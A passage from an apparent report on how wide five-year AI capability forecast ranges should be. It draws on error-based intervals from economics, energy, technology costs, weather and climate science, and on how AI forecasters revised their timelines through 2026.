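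No field with a good record closely resembles five-year forecasting of AI capability. AI capability grows like an epidemic, five years is beyond the horizon at which economists' ranges became too narrow, and AI forecasters get less feedback than the finance chiefs, who had plenty and barely learned from it. This suggests that five-year ranges are more likely to be too narrow than too wide, but it doesn't show by how much. The finance chiefs' factor of 2.7 may not apply, because it comes from a quantity that has varied around a fairly stable average for decades, and AI capability has no such average.

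## Fields that set ranges from their own past errors

Some organisations set the range around a new forecast by measuring how far their earlier forecasts missed, rather than relying on forecasters to say how wide it should be. Those past errors include the effects of surprises, faulty models and bad data, so the range allows for mistakes that nobody would have thought to list in advance.

### From old errors to a new range

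Statisticians call a range based on past forecast errors an empirical prediction interval. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to a 1971 paper by Williams and Goodman. The forecaster compares old forecasts with their outcomes to calculate the errors. Errors usually grow with lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks), so the forecaster groups them by lead time. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the errors in a group give the ends of an 80% interval around a new forecast with the same lead time.

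In an invented example, a forecaster has made nine one-year forecasts of AI time horizons. Dividing each outcome by its forecast gives ratios of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5. The new forecast is 30 hours. The nine ratios leave ten gaps, counting the one below the smallest ratio and the one above the largest. If the next ratio comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to fall in any gap. The outcome therefore has a 10% chance of falling below 15 hours (0.5 × 30) and a 10% chance of exceeding 75 hours (2.5 × 30). Without assuming a shape for the distribution, an 80% interval needs at least nine past ratios, a 90% interval needs 19 and a 95% interval needs 39.

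| Use of the nine errors | 10th percentile | Middle | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 15 hours | 33 | 75 |
| Centred on the new forecast | 14 hours | 30 | 68 |
| Bell curve with the same spread, on a logarithmic scale | 16 hours | 30 | 56 |

The first row raises the middle to 33 hours because past outcomes were typically 10% above the forecasts. The other two rows don't include that correction. The bell curve has a lower top end because a single large miss affects it less.

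All three ranges are based on the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones. The assumption fails if the forecasters change their methods, or if the forecast quantity becomes more erratic or is measured differently. Past errors can't show whether any of these changes is about to happen.

### The Federal Reserve's benchmarks

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has published its members' views on forecast uncertainty since November 2007. Each participant says whether the uncertainty around their own projections of economic activity and inflation is higher, lower or about the same as in the past. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) documents the benchmarks for past uncertainty, which are root mean squared errors averaged over various private and government forecasters for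 the previous twenty years. If errors are unbiased and bell-shaped, a band of one such error on either side of a projection contains 68% of outcomes, so it is narrower than an 80% interval.

The benchmarks use other forecasters' errors, so the committee doesn't have to wait years for a record of its own. This works as long as the committee's projections are about as accurate as those of the other forecasters. Participants can still use judgement, but they express it as a departure from a measured number.

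The twenty-year window is a weakness when conditions change. The twenty years before the first publication included two fairly mild recessions, and a much deeper one began in December 2007. Benchmarks based on the earlier period would have been too narrow for the deeper recession, and could widen only after the large errors occurred.

### Thirty years of energy projections

Kaack and colleagues tested error-based ranges on the US Energy Information Administration's Annual Energy Outlook, which gives a central projection, called the reference case, and a set of scenarios without probabilities. For 18 quantities, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales, they built ranges from the record for 1985–2002 and tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, except 2009. They scored four methods with the CRPS, which rewards calibration and sharpness.

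| Method | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Bell curve from past forecast errors | 9 |
| Past errors, centred on the new projection | 4 |
| Bell curve from past changes in the quantity itself | 3 |
| Past errors as they stand | 2 |

The scenarios did much worse. On average, only 14% of the actual values fell between the lowest and highest scenarios. The agency intends them only to test the effect of changing a few assumptions, but anyone who used them as a forecast range would have been badly misled.

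The method in the third row needs no old forecasts. To set a range for five years ahead, it takes every pair of historical values five years apart and measures how much the changes between them vary. Kaack and colleagues recommend it where the forecasting record is short, and it came second for another eight quantities. It could suit AI measures that have a longer history of results than of forecasts, though it treats steady growth as part of the uncertainty unless the forecaster removes the trend first.

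The spread of past errors was a better guide to future errors than their direction. Correcting for past bias improved the projections for coal production and residential energy use, but for most quantities the uncorrected reference case was closer to the outcome. Coal price projections were too high for many years and then too low for many years, so anyone who lowered them after the first run of errors would have made the later errors larger.

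Even this record has only 31 errors for lead times up to three years, 19 for twelve years and one for 21 years, so Kaack and colleagues stopped at twelve. The longer lead times also overlap heavily. They thought the errors were unlikely to be stable over time, because the agency kept changing its models and markets and regulations also changed. The method still performed better than the scenarios, but the test covers little more than one decade.

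### Weather forecasts and their many outcomes

Weather services have far more errors to learn from. The "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane maps, for example, is an empirical prediction interval. For everyday weather, services also run a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of these runs, called an ensemble, to estimate how uncertain a particular day's weather is.

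Over many days, the average squared error of the ensemble's mean should roughly equal the average variance of the runs. Suppose the runs for next-day temperature have a typical standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, but the root mean squared error of their mean is 2.1 degrees. The spread is too small, and the service should multiply it by 1.4 (2.1 / 1.5), the same calculation as the width factor. With enough cases, the service can also group days by spread and check that errors are larger when the runs disagree more.

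Daily forecasts make such fine corrections possible. If errors a week apart are nearly independent, a decade of next-day forecasts for one city gives about 520 independent outcomes, enough to estimate the width factor to within about 6%. More cities add evidence, although neighbouring ones share the same weather. Atmospheric physics also stays the same from decade to decade. One-year AI forecasts give only ten non-overlapping periods in a decade.

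### How errors grow with lead time

Technology costs are a closer match for AI capability, because many of them change by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how the error of a simple trend forecast should grow with lead time, then checked the result on historical costs. The forecast starts from the latest value and extends the average yearly change over the last m years. If K is the standard deviation of yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

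K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from shocks after the forecast. Each year adds a new, permanent shock, so their combined variance grows in proportion to the number of years. The second term comes from error in the estimated trend. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the yearly rate is multiplied by τ, so its variance is multiplied by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

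The formula for a fitted line instead assumes that shocks don't carry over to the next result, so its scatter term is the same for every lead time. Farmer and Lafond found that letting shocks accumulate gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times. They also cite research in which ranges calculated from the scatter around a fitted model were too narrow for new outcomes.

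To test the formula, they pretended to stand at each past date in the cost records of 53 technologies, used only the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with lead time much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Yearly changes turned out to be persistent, so a year of unusually fast improvement tended to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra parameter, θ, which changes the variance to

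[K²/(1 + θ²)] × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

With θ at 0.63 for every technology, the formula matched the errors well across all 20 lead times. The next table shows the typical error calculated from the formula, as a multiple of the one-year error.

| Trend estimate and persistence | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend known exactly, θ = 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
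| 5 yearly changes, θ = 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 16 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 5 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.6 |

The match is less impressive than the number of forecasts suggests. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors, while averaging each technology's own estimate gave 0.25, which was inconsistent with the data. The higher figure may compensate for other faults in the model. The forecasts overlap, and 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. The researchers also dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to leave out.

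For solar panels, the method used 33 yearly changes and a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. It projected a fall of about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The published parameters imply an 80% interval for 2030 of roughly $0.04 to $0.56 per watt. The range is wide despite three decades of data, mainly because solar prices deviated far from their trend in the early 2000s.

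*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* made an earlier projection from solar data up to 2009, and its range widened in a similar way. It projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges show the expected size of the error, but the paper doesn't state how likely the actual cost is to fall within them, so nobody can check their coverage against a stated level.

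Comparing two trend methods doesn't necessarily show how uncertain either one is. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, which assume that costs fall as producers gain experience. The two methods' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. AI forecasts based on release dates and on computing power might likewise agree because computing power grew steadily over time in the past, and they might miss in the same direction if progress changes pace.

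### Experts and models on energy costs

Ranges based on past errors would be less useful if experts could foresee changes that past data miss. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and two co-authors tested this for six energy technologies. They compared actual 2019 costs with ranges that experts had given in earlier surveys and with ranges that four trend models produced from data available at various past dates. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to those costs.

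The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile and extended at most ten years ahead, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the climate research centre CMCC. Costs for five of the six technologies fell faster than the median forecasts from both experts and models. The researchers think that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six outcomes are not independent tests. The researchers also warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

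The experts' overprecision fits a wider pattern. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with outcomes falling outside their ranges too often. The experts in Meng's study also generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030. The models did not predict the faster fall in costs, but the ranges they derived from past data were wide enough to contain more of the outcomes than the experts' ranges did.

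The direction of the misses varies between datasets. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than forecast at long lead times, though there was statistical evidence of bias only beyond 11 years. Energy technologies improved faster than forecast up to 2019, and *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries have remained too pessimistic. A bias can last for years when one cause affects a whole sector, but neither record is a reason to shift AI forecasts in a particular direction.

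### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters can use the same procedure, but they can't reuse the error sizes from other fields. DNA sequencing improved fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data, with its cost halving about every ten months. METR's slowest published doubling time for AI time horizons is about seven months, so every trend in the other fields' data is slower.

Speed matters because technologies that improved faster also had more erratic yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relationship with a straight line and with a curve. For a quantity that doubles every 207 days, the line gives a yearly standard deviation of 1.4 doublings and the curve gives 0.8. At METR's 89-day doubling time, they give 3.1 and 1.6. Two reasonable fits to the same data therefore differ by a factor of about two when extended to AI's pace. Benchmark percentages are even less comparable, because they stop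 at 100%.

Past errors in AI forecasts would be the natural replacement, but there are very few of them. The table counts the separate periods covered by the main published checks of people's benchmark forecasts. The forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2025 looked about one year ahead, and those in the 2022 forecasting tournament looked two years ahead. The third column shows how many non-overlapping tests METR's time horizons could provide from 2019 to early 2026 if the first two years are used to estimate a trend.

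| Lead time | Periods checked, people's forecasts | Tests possible, time horizons | Errors in the US energy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 5 | 31 |
| 2 years | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| 5 years | 0 | 1 | 19 to 31, overlapping |

None of the AI records has the nine past errors needed to set an 80% interval without assuming a shape for the error distribution. Metaculus' AI questions from 2019 extend the record somewhat, but those that had resolved by June 2023 can't have run much longer than four years. Older forecasts are unlikely to supply the missing errors. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy looked for a track record of forecasts ten or more years ahead and found that they were often too vague to judge and rarely came with a stated confidence.

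Other fields have used data from similar cases when they had little of their own. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex and how customised a technology's components are. They then used the improvement rates of past technologies with similar ratings. In a check on three energy technologies, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. A forecaster could similarly use forecast errors from older AI benchmarks with the same kind of task and the same distance from the maximum score.

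Farmer and Lafond's most useful result for five-year forecasts is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose a forecaster's one-year errors for time horizons have a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, an invented figure. The 80% interval one year ahead then extends about one doubling, or a factor of 2, either side of the median. If the trend is estimated from five yearly changes and θ is 0.63, the five-year error is 3.7 times as large, so the interval extends 3.8 doublings, or a factor of 14, either side. If the trend were known exactly and shocks didn't persist, the factor would be about 5.

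Using only recent data also widens the interval, because a short window makes the estimated growth rate less certain and the resulting error grows quickly with lead time. Someone who estimates the trend from growth since 2024 has about two yearly changes to work with. Under the formula, that makes the five-year error 4.4 times the one-year error and widens the interval to a factor of about 22 either side. Farmer and Lafond never tested the formula on so few changes, so the exact number is not very reliable.

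Measurement noise adds to the one-year error, but it doesn't accumulate as real changes in progress do. Multiplying the whole one-year error by 3.7 would therefore make the five-year range too wide. The forecaster should subtract the measurement variance from the one-year error variance, scale up the remainder, and then add the measurement variance back. This could matter a great deal for the strongest models METR has measured, because the noise in a single estimate may be as large as a year's forecast error.

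Farmer and Lafond's errors include some changes of trend, since several of their technologies had clear breaks. Whether trends in AI break more often is unknown. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies the cost of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that defensible models can give very different projections even when they assume the same learning rate. The borrowed growth rate is therefore a better starting point for a five-year range than the error of a fitted line, but using it still assumes that AI progress will be about as regular as the fall in the price of chemicals and transistors.

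## What to do when progress runs near the middle of the range

A five-year range for time horizons that extends a factor of 14 above and below its median can start to look too wide after a year or two of progress near the middle. Some recent AI progress has been close to the middle. The Epoch Capabilities Index was still close to its recent trend in September 2026, and the AI Digest survey's median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks.

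Two arguments support narrowing a range when progress runs near its middle. First, an outcome near the middle is more likely if the range was too wide than if its width was right. Second, the forecaster has learned something about the pace of progress since setting the range and should use that information. Both arguments are sound, but they justify different amounts of narrowing, and the second applies even when the outcome is far from the middle.

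### How much a central outcome reveals about width

If an 80% interval has the right width and errors follow a bell curve, the outcome falls in the middle third of the interval about 33% of the time.

| Stated 80% interval | Chance that the outcome falls in its middle third |
|---|---|
| Half as wide as it should be | 17% |
| Right width | 33% |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 61% |

One outcome in the middle third therefore favours "twice too wide" over "right width" by 61 to 33, or about 1.8 to 1. Three independent outcomes favour it by about 6 to 1. But if someone checks the same index in January, May and September and finds it on trend each time, the three results mostly reflect the same trend. Together they count as little more than one independent outcome, so the ratio stays only slightly above 1.8 to 1.

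Suppose a forecaster thinks a stated 80% interval is equally likely to be the right width or twice as wide as it should be. Allowing for both possibilities, the best 80% interval is 74% as wide as the stated one. If one outcome then falls in the middle third of the stated interval, the forecaster should reduce that figure to 66%. If three independent outcomes fall there, the figure should be 55%.

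Outcomes far from the middle of the range can be much stronger evidence about its width than outcomes near the middle. Even an outcome exactly on the median favours "twice too wide" over "right width" by at most 2 to 1. An outcome at the edge of the 80% interval favours "right width" by about 6 to 1, which is enough to cancel three independent outcomes in the middle third.

The starting odds also matter. Evidence from other fields suggests that five-year ranges are more likely to be too narrow than too wide. A forecaster might start with a 50% chance that a range is half as wide as it should be, a 40% chance that it is right and a 10% chance that it is twice as wide as it should be. After one outcome near the middle of the range, these become 30%, 48% and 22%. The chance that the range is too wide has more than doubled, but it is still the lowest of the three.

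These calculations also assume that the outcome and the range have the same lead time. An outcome near the middle of the range after one year is evidence about one-year ranges, but it is weaker evidence about five-year ranges, because most of a five-year range's width comes from uncertainty about the four years still to come.

### What the first year of data adds

The argument from learning is easiest to see in an invented example. Each year, AI time horizons grow by an underlying rate plus a shock specific to that year, and the shocks are permanent. The forecaster expects a rate of 3 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 1, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.7. If V is the variance of the rate, the variance of growth over the next k years is

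k² × V + k × 0.7².

Before any data arrive, V is 1. The variance for years two to five is then 16 + 1.96 = 17.96, and the standard deviation is 4.2 doublings. Measuring the first year's growth reduces the variance of the rate to

V = 1 / (1/1² + 1/0.7²) = 0.33.

The variance for the remaining four years falls to 7.2 and the standard deviation to 2.7, so the range narrows by 37%. The growth the forecaster measured moves the centre of the range but doesn't affect its width, because neither formula includes it.

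| Growth in the first year | Percentile of the original forecast | 80% interval for growth over the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 5th | 3.2 to 10.1 doublings |
| 3 doublings | 50th | 8.6 to 15.4 doublings |
| 5 doublings | 95th | 13.9 to 20.8 doublings |

A forecaster who knows the variances, as here, would be wrong to narrow the range after a reading near the middle but leave it unchanged after a surprising one.

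The 37% also depends on the underlying rate staying the same for five years. Suppose the rate may shift at the start of the third year, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings a year. AI has seen larger shifts, since METR's fitted growth was 1.8 doublings a year for 2019–2025 but 4.1 since 2024. The shift would affect the last three years, so it adds 3² × 1.5² = 20.25 to the variance, and the first year's reading can't reduce that added variance.

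| 80% interval, in doublings either side of the median | Constant rate | Rate may shift from year three |
|---|---|---|
| Years two to five, before any data | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Years two to five, after one year's data | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Narrowing | 37% | 15% |
| Years three to five, before any data | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Years three to five, after two years' data | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Narrowing | 44% | 13% |

A second year of data helps narrow the range further if the rate of progress is constant, but it adds almost nothing if the rate may shift later, because that year also comes before the shift. Even after two years of perfectly steady progress, the forecaster could still need most of the range's original width.

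### Weighing rival scenarios

Whether a reading falls near the middle of the range matters more when the forecaster is choosing between different accounts of the future. In another invented example, a forecaster gives 25% to AI progress stalling, 50% to it continuing and 25% to it accelerating. First-year growth then comes out near the trend. The forecaster had put the chance of such a reading at 10% if progress was stalling, 40% if it was continuing and 20% if it was accelerating. To get the new weights, the forecaster multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the reading under that account, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

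| Scenario | Weight before | Chance of the reading | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 25% | 10% | 0.025 | 9% |
| Continued | 50% | 40% | 0.200 | 73% |
| Accelerating | 25% | 20% | 0.050 | 18% |

If the scenarios cover separate parts of the scale, the original 80% interval ran from "stalled" to "accelerating". The central reading reduces the probability of "stalled" to below 10%, which moves the low end of the interval up into "continued". The high end stays in "accelerating", so the range narrows only from below.

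But if the acceleration would not start until the third year, a reading near the trend would be just as likely under "accelerating" as under "continued". When the chances of such a reading under the three scenarios are 10%, 40% and 40%, the weights become 8%, 62% and 31%, so steady early progress makes a later acceleration more likely than before. If all three scenarios have the same early pace, the weights don't change, however close the reading is to the trend.

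### Which AI scenarios predict a different start

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration. The OECD says its four scenarios for 2030 contributed to that report. Because the OECD didn't assign probabilities to these scenarios, nobody can calculate how much their range should narrow, but readers can ask which of them would have predicted the progress so far.

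A forecast that AI capabilities will plateau at their early 2026 level implies almost no further progress, so every new record counts against it, but a forecast of a stall beginning in 2029 implies nothing unusual before then. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin gives a specific reason to take a late slowdown seriously. AI companies have been able to expand quickly by taking chips away from phones, games and other uses. By 2030 they are on track to use a huge fraction of all the chips and memory that factories make, and their computing power could then grow only as fast as total production.

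Acceleration may also start late. If it comes from AI systems doing AI research, progress could look ordinary until they can do most of that work. The AI Futures Project expects progress to stay steadily exponential for some time, then speed up as AI approaches the ability to replace human programmers. Progress near the middle of the range in 2025 and 2026 is therefore good evidence against an immediate plateau or takeoff, but poor evidence about how fast progress will be in 2029 or 2030.

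Signs other than the headline trend may show sooner which scenario is happening. Wiblin lists four questions that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 years or more: how many skills an AI needs to improve itself, whether current methods miss some essential ability, whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. The table lists signs a forecaster could watch for on each question and on his point about chips.

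| What to watch | Points to slower progress | Points to faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without an automatic check, such as running a shop | Little improvement while coding improves quickly | Improvement nearly as fast as in coding |
| Original research ideas | Humans still supply nearly all of them | AI systems supply them regularly |
| Companies that have automated most of their coding | New models arrive no faster | New models arrive clearly faster |
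| Computing power for training | Growth slows as spare chip production runs out | Growth keeps its pace |

These signs are most useful when forecasters say in advance what they expect. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did so in the organisation's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which responds to Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027. He expects events to have clearly falsified that prediction by mid-2027. For early 2027, he instead expects systems that perhaps double the speed of research engineering at AI companies and succeed more often than not at tasks that take an engineer a full day. The two forecasts differ enough that measuring progress on one date could greatly change the weight given to each.

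### How climate scientists narrow their projections

Climate scientists have asked the same question about warming. *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed the recently observed warming* compares up to 21 years of projections from three generations of climate models with temperatures over land. The projections were close but slightly too low. The paper warns against drawing confident conclusions about longer periods, because natural variability can strongly affect temperatures over 20 years or less.

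Climate researchers narrow long-range projections by looking for something they can measure today that correlates with future warming across many climate models, a relationship they call an emergent constraint. According to *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science* (2026), a static constraint uses a feature of the undisturbed climate, while a dynamic one uses an early response to the same kind of pressure that will drive the later change. Tokarska and co-authors used a dynamic constraint in 2020, when they narrowed projections of future warming using past warming. Using a year of AI growth to forecast the next four resembles a dynamic constraint.

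If ρ is the correlation between the early reading and the final outcome, and both follow bell curves, then

remaining standard deviation = original standard deviation × √(1 − ρ²).

The early reading accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in the outcome, leaving 1 − ρ². Width scales with the square root of variance, so the remaining range is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the original.

| Correlation ρ | Narrowing of the range |
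|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 69% |

Moderate correlations narrow a range only a little. In the five-year example, first-year growth has a correlation of 0.77 with growth over the next four years, which narrows the range by 37%. The possible shift in year three lowers the correlation to 0.53 and the narrowing to 15%.

*A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints* (Bowman, Cressie and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the observation was very close to the models' average. Snow reflects sunlight, so losing it speeds up warming. Across 25 climate models, the loss of reflectivity per degree of warming during the spring thaw correlated at 0.86 with the loss per degree by the end of the century. Satellites and temperature records put the spring figure at −0.87% per degree, and the models' average was −0.86%. The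 observation barely moved the centre of the long-term projection, but it cut the standard deviation from 0.317 to 0.170. Under the bell-curve assumption, an equally precise observation far from the average would have cut it by the same amount.

Bowman and colleagues also allow for error in the observation. The share of variance that remains is

1 − ρ² / (1 + 1/SNR),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true early values divided by the variance of the measurement error. The satellite data were precise, so this made little difference. Had the error been as large as the spread of the models, the standard deviation would have fallen by only about a fifth.

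The correction matters much more for AI. METR's reading for Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. With that much error in the first-year reading, the range in the constant-rate example narrows by 21% instead of 37%, even if the forecaster knows the starting level exactly.

### Where the climate method can mislead

An emergent constraint applies a correlation found across climate models to the real world. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, argue that the usual calculation treats reality as if it were one more model from the same group. If every model leaves out a process that matters, the constrained range is too narrow. They instead give the real world its own slope, intercept and scatter, centred on the models' values, and researchers state how far these might differ. Setting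 the differences to zero gives the usual method.

Allowing for a possible change of rate in the five-year example has a similar effect. Without it, the calculation assumes that the next four years will follow the same process as the first. AI forecasters rarely have close to 25 separately built models, so the correlation usually comes from a single model and its assumptions about changes of pace. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) argues that such relationships should rest on well-founded physical principles, but AI progress has no comparable laws to check them against.

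The choice of past period can also mislead. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* uses warming from 1970 to 2022 to constrain warming for 2081–2100, because the trend over that period had the highest correlation with later warming across climate models. It attributes this to greenhouse gases dominating the trend in those years, as they will in future, because changes in air pollution had relatively little effect. A long period also helps to average out natural swings, but even with 53 years of data, allowing for Pacific variability raised the projection. AI forecasters who fit a trend from 2024 have less than three years of data to average out a lucky run of AI models.

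Revising a measurement can shift all the forecasts calibrated to it. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2* reports that, for strong cuts in emissions, the three models that best matched past warming agreed on future warming to within about 0.1°C. But when some groups matched their models to a newer version of the temperature record, which shows more past warming, their projections became noticeably warmer. The paper warns that constraining models in this way can lead to overconfidence. Forecasters who calibrate several models of AI progress to one version of METR's suite face the same risk, since the models will agree partly because they were fitted to the same measurements.

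Observations can also be evidence mainly against one end of a range. *Increased risk of near term global warming* notes that a third of the latest climate models put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, above 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with historical warming, which suggests about 2.5°C. In 2020, Sherwood and co-authors narrowed the range for climate sensitivity by combining several kinds of evidence. Combining evidence helps most when the errors have different causes. In AI, benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenue all depend on the same few models, so combining them helps less than it seems to.

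### Lasting disagreement as a reason for width

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that new data will soon settle when AI will transform the world. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he argues for a wide distribution for two reasons. First, well-informed people from many fields still disagree after years of shared evidence, and a narrow range would imply very little chance that some of them understand the question better than you do. Second, many of the experts have wide ranges themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his short timelines, gave a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

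Ord also expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events. In terms of the formula, he claims a low correlation between next year's progress and the arrival date. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project offer some support. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland share a model and see the same data. In early 2026, both brought forward their median dates for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. Kokotajlo moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030, which still left them about two years apart.

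However, adding the spread of forecasters' medians to ranges that are already well calibrated counts their disagreement twice and makes the combined range too wide, as it would for any panel. Ord's argument is also weaker for forecasts that can be checked often, because forecasters who repeatedly miss next year's benchmark scores have a weaker claim to equal weight. Nobody has a track record on the arrival of transformative AI.

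Critics argue that part of Ord's range comes from a loose definition. He describes transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. They point out that these two conditions could be met years apart. Ord answers that with a precise milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, people would still have to forecast how that milestone relates to what they care about. A precise milestone does make the range narrower and possible to score, but anyone who uses it to plan for the vaguer event has to add the uncertainty about how the two are related.

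Other critics accept the wide range but still want most people to prepare for early dates, because early arrival is more dangerous and leaves less time to act. Their argument is about how to use the range and gives no reason to narrow it. One forecaster challenges the width more directly, having found that deferring to other experts made their own distribution only slightly wider and its median slightly later. How much disagreement widens a forecast depends on how much the forecaster trusts the people who disagree.

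### How forecasters have revised their timelines

Greenblatt's revisions are close to a real version of the three-scenario example. At the start of 2025, he thought a burst of very fast progress was plausible that year, perhaps with time horizons reaching 8 hours by late summer. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that time horizons had instead doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without a very large jump. The table shows his probabilities for when AI would be able to fully automate AI research.

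| Date of forecast | Before 2029 | 2029 to 2032 | 2033 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| After GPT-5, August 2025 | 15% | 30% | 55% |

After progress ran on or slightly above trend, Greenblatt cut the fastest scenario's weight by two-fifths. Greenblatt thought this progress was also evidence against an early plateau, but weaker evidence, so the weight moved to both of the later periods.

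The reduction in the early tail did not last. By early 2026, several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and AI systems were completing some software projects that would take people months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised the chance of full automation before 2029 from about 15% to about 26%. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times those on METR's suite, but now put the ratio at around 20. A forecaster who had cut off the early tail in August 2025 because progress looked ordinary would have had to restore it within months.

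This back-and-forth doesn't show that Greenblatt overreacted. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question resolves. For a starting probability of 25%, that is 0.19, while the squares of a 10-point fall and an 11-point rise add up to only 0.02. But Greenblatt also says that his numbers are unstable and that a week of further thought moved them noticeably, so part of his uncertainty is about his own judgement and would not show up in any trend.

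Wiblin, by contrast, widened his range after a central outcome. Time horizons, the most closely watched measure of AI progress, kept doubling every four months as he had expected, which gave him no reason to change his forecast. But useful AI agents arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed, revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research. Overall, he shortened his timelines by about a year. He still sees a real chance that progress will take until the mid-2030s, so the early end of his range moved closer and the late end stayed roughly where it was.

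Changes of judgement can matter as much as new measurements. When Kokotajlo brought his date forward in early 2026, he had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If each doubling takes four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but could easily increase it. Progress at the expected pace or faster would probably make the forecasters slightly more confident. Slower progress might make them less confident, because the arrival date would then depend on later years, when growth in computing power and research staff is likely to be slower and the possible dates are more spread out.

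The reply agrees with a general rule of probability:

original variance = average remaining variance + variance of the revised centres.

The remaining variance is therefore smaller on average, but some readings can increase it. A forecaster who raises the chance of an acceleration from 10% to 50% after a surprising year has become less certain about the future. This can't happen in the five-year example, where the forecaster knows all the variances, but it can whenever a forecaster is weighing competing scenarios.

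The project's August 2026 update fits the reply. Its timelines became only slightly shorter, and its authors felt somewhat more confident, though they attributed this to better modelling as well as new evidence. They also clarified that their dates assume AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. A forecast of when the milestone will actually arrive also has to include the chance that governments or companies slow development, which extends the late end of the range.

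### When to keep, narrow or widen the range

The table lists conditions for changing a range partway through its period. They apply after the forecaster has adjusted the range for the time already passed, because a forecast for four more years should be narrower than one for five even without new information.

| What the forecaster finds | What to do with the remaining range |
|---|---|
| The new reading pins down the growth rate, and a change of pace is unlikely | Narrow by the factor √(1 − ρ²), wherever the reading fell |
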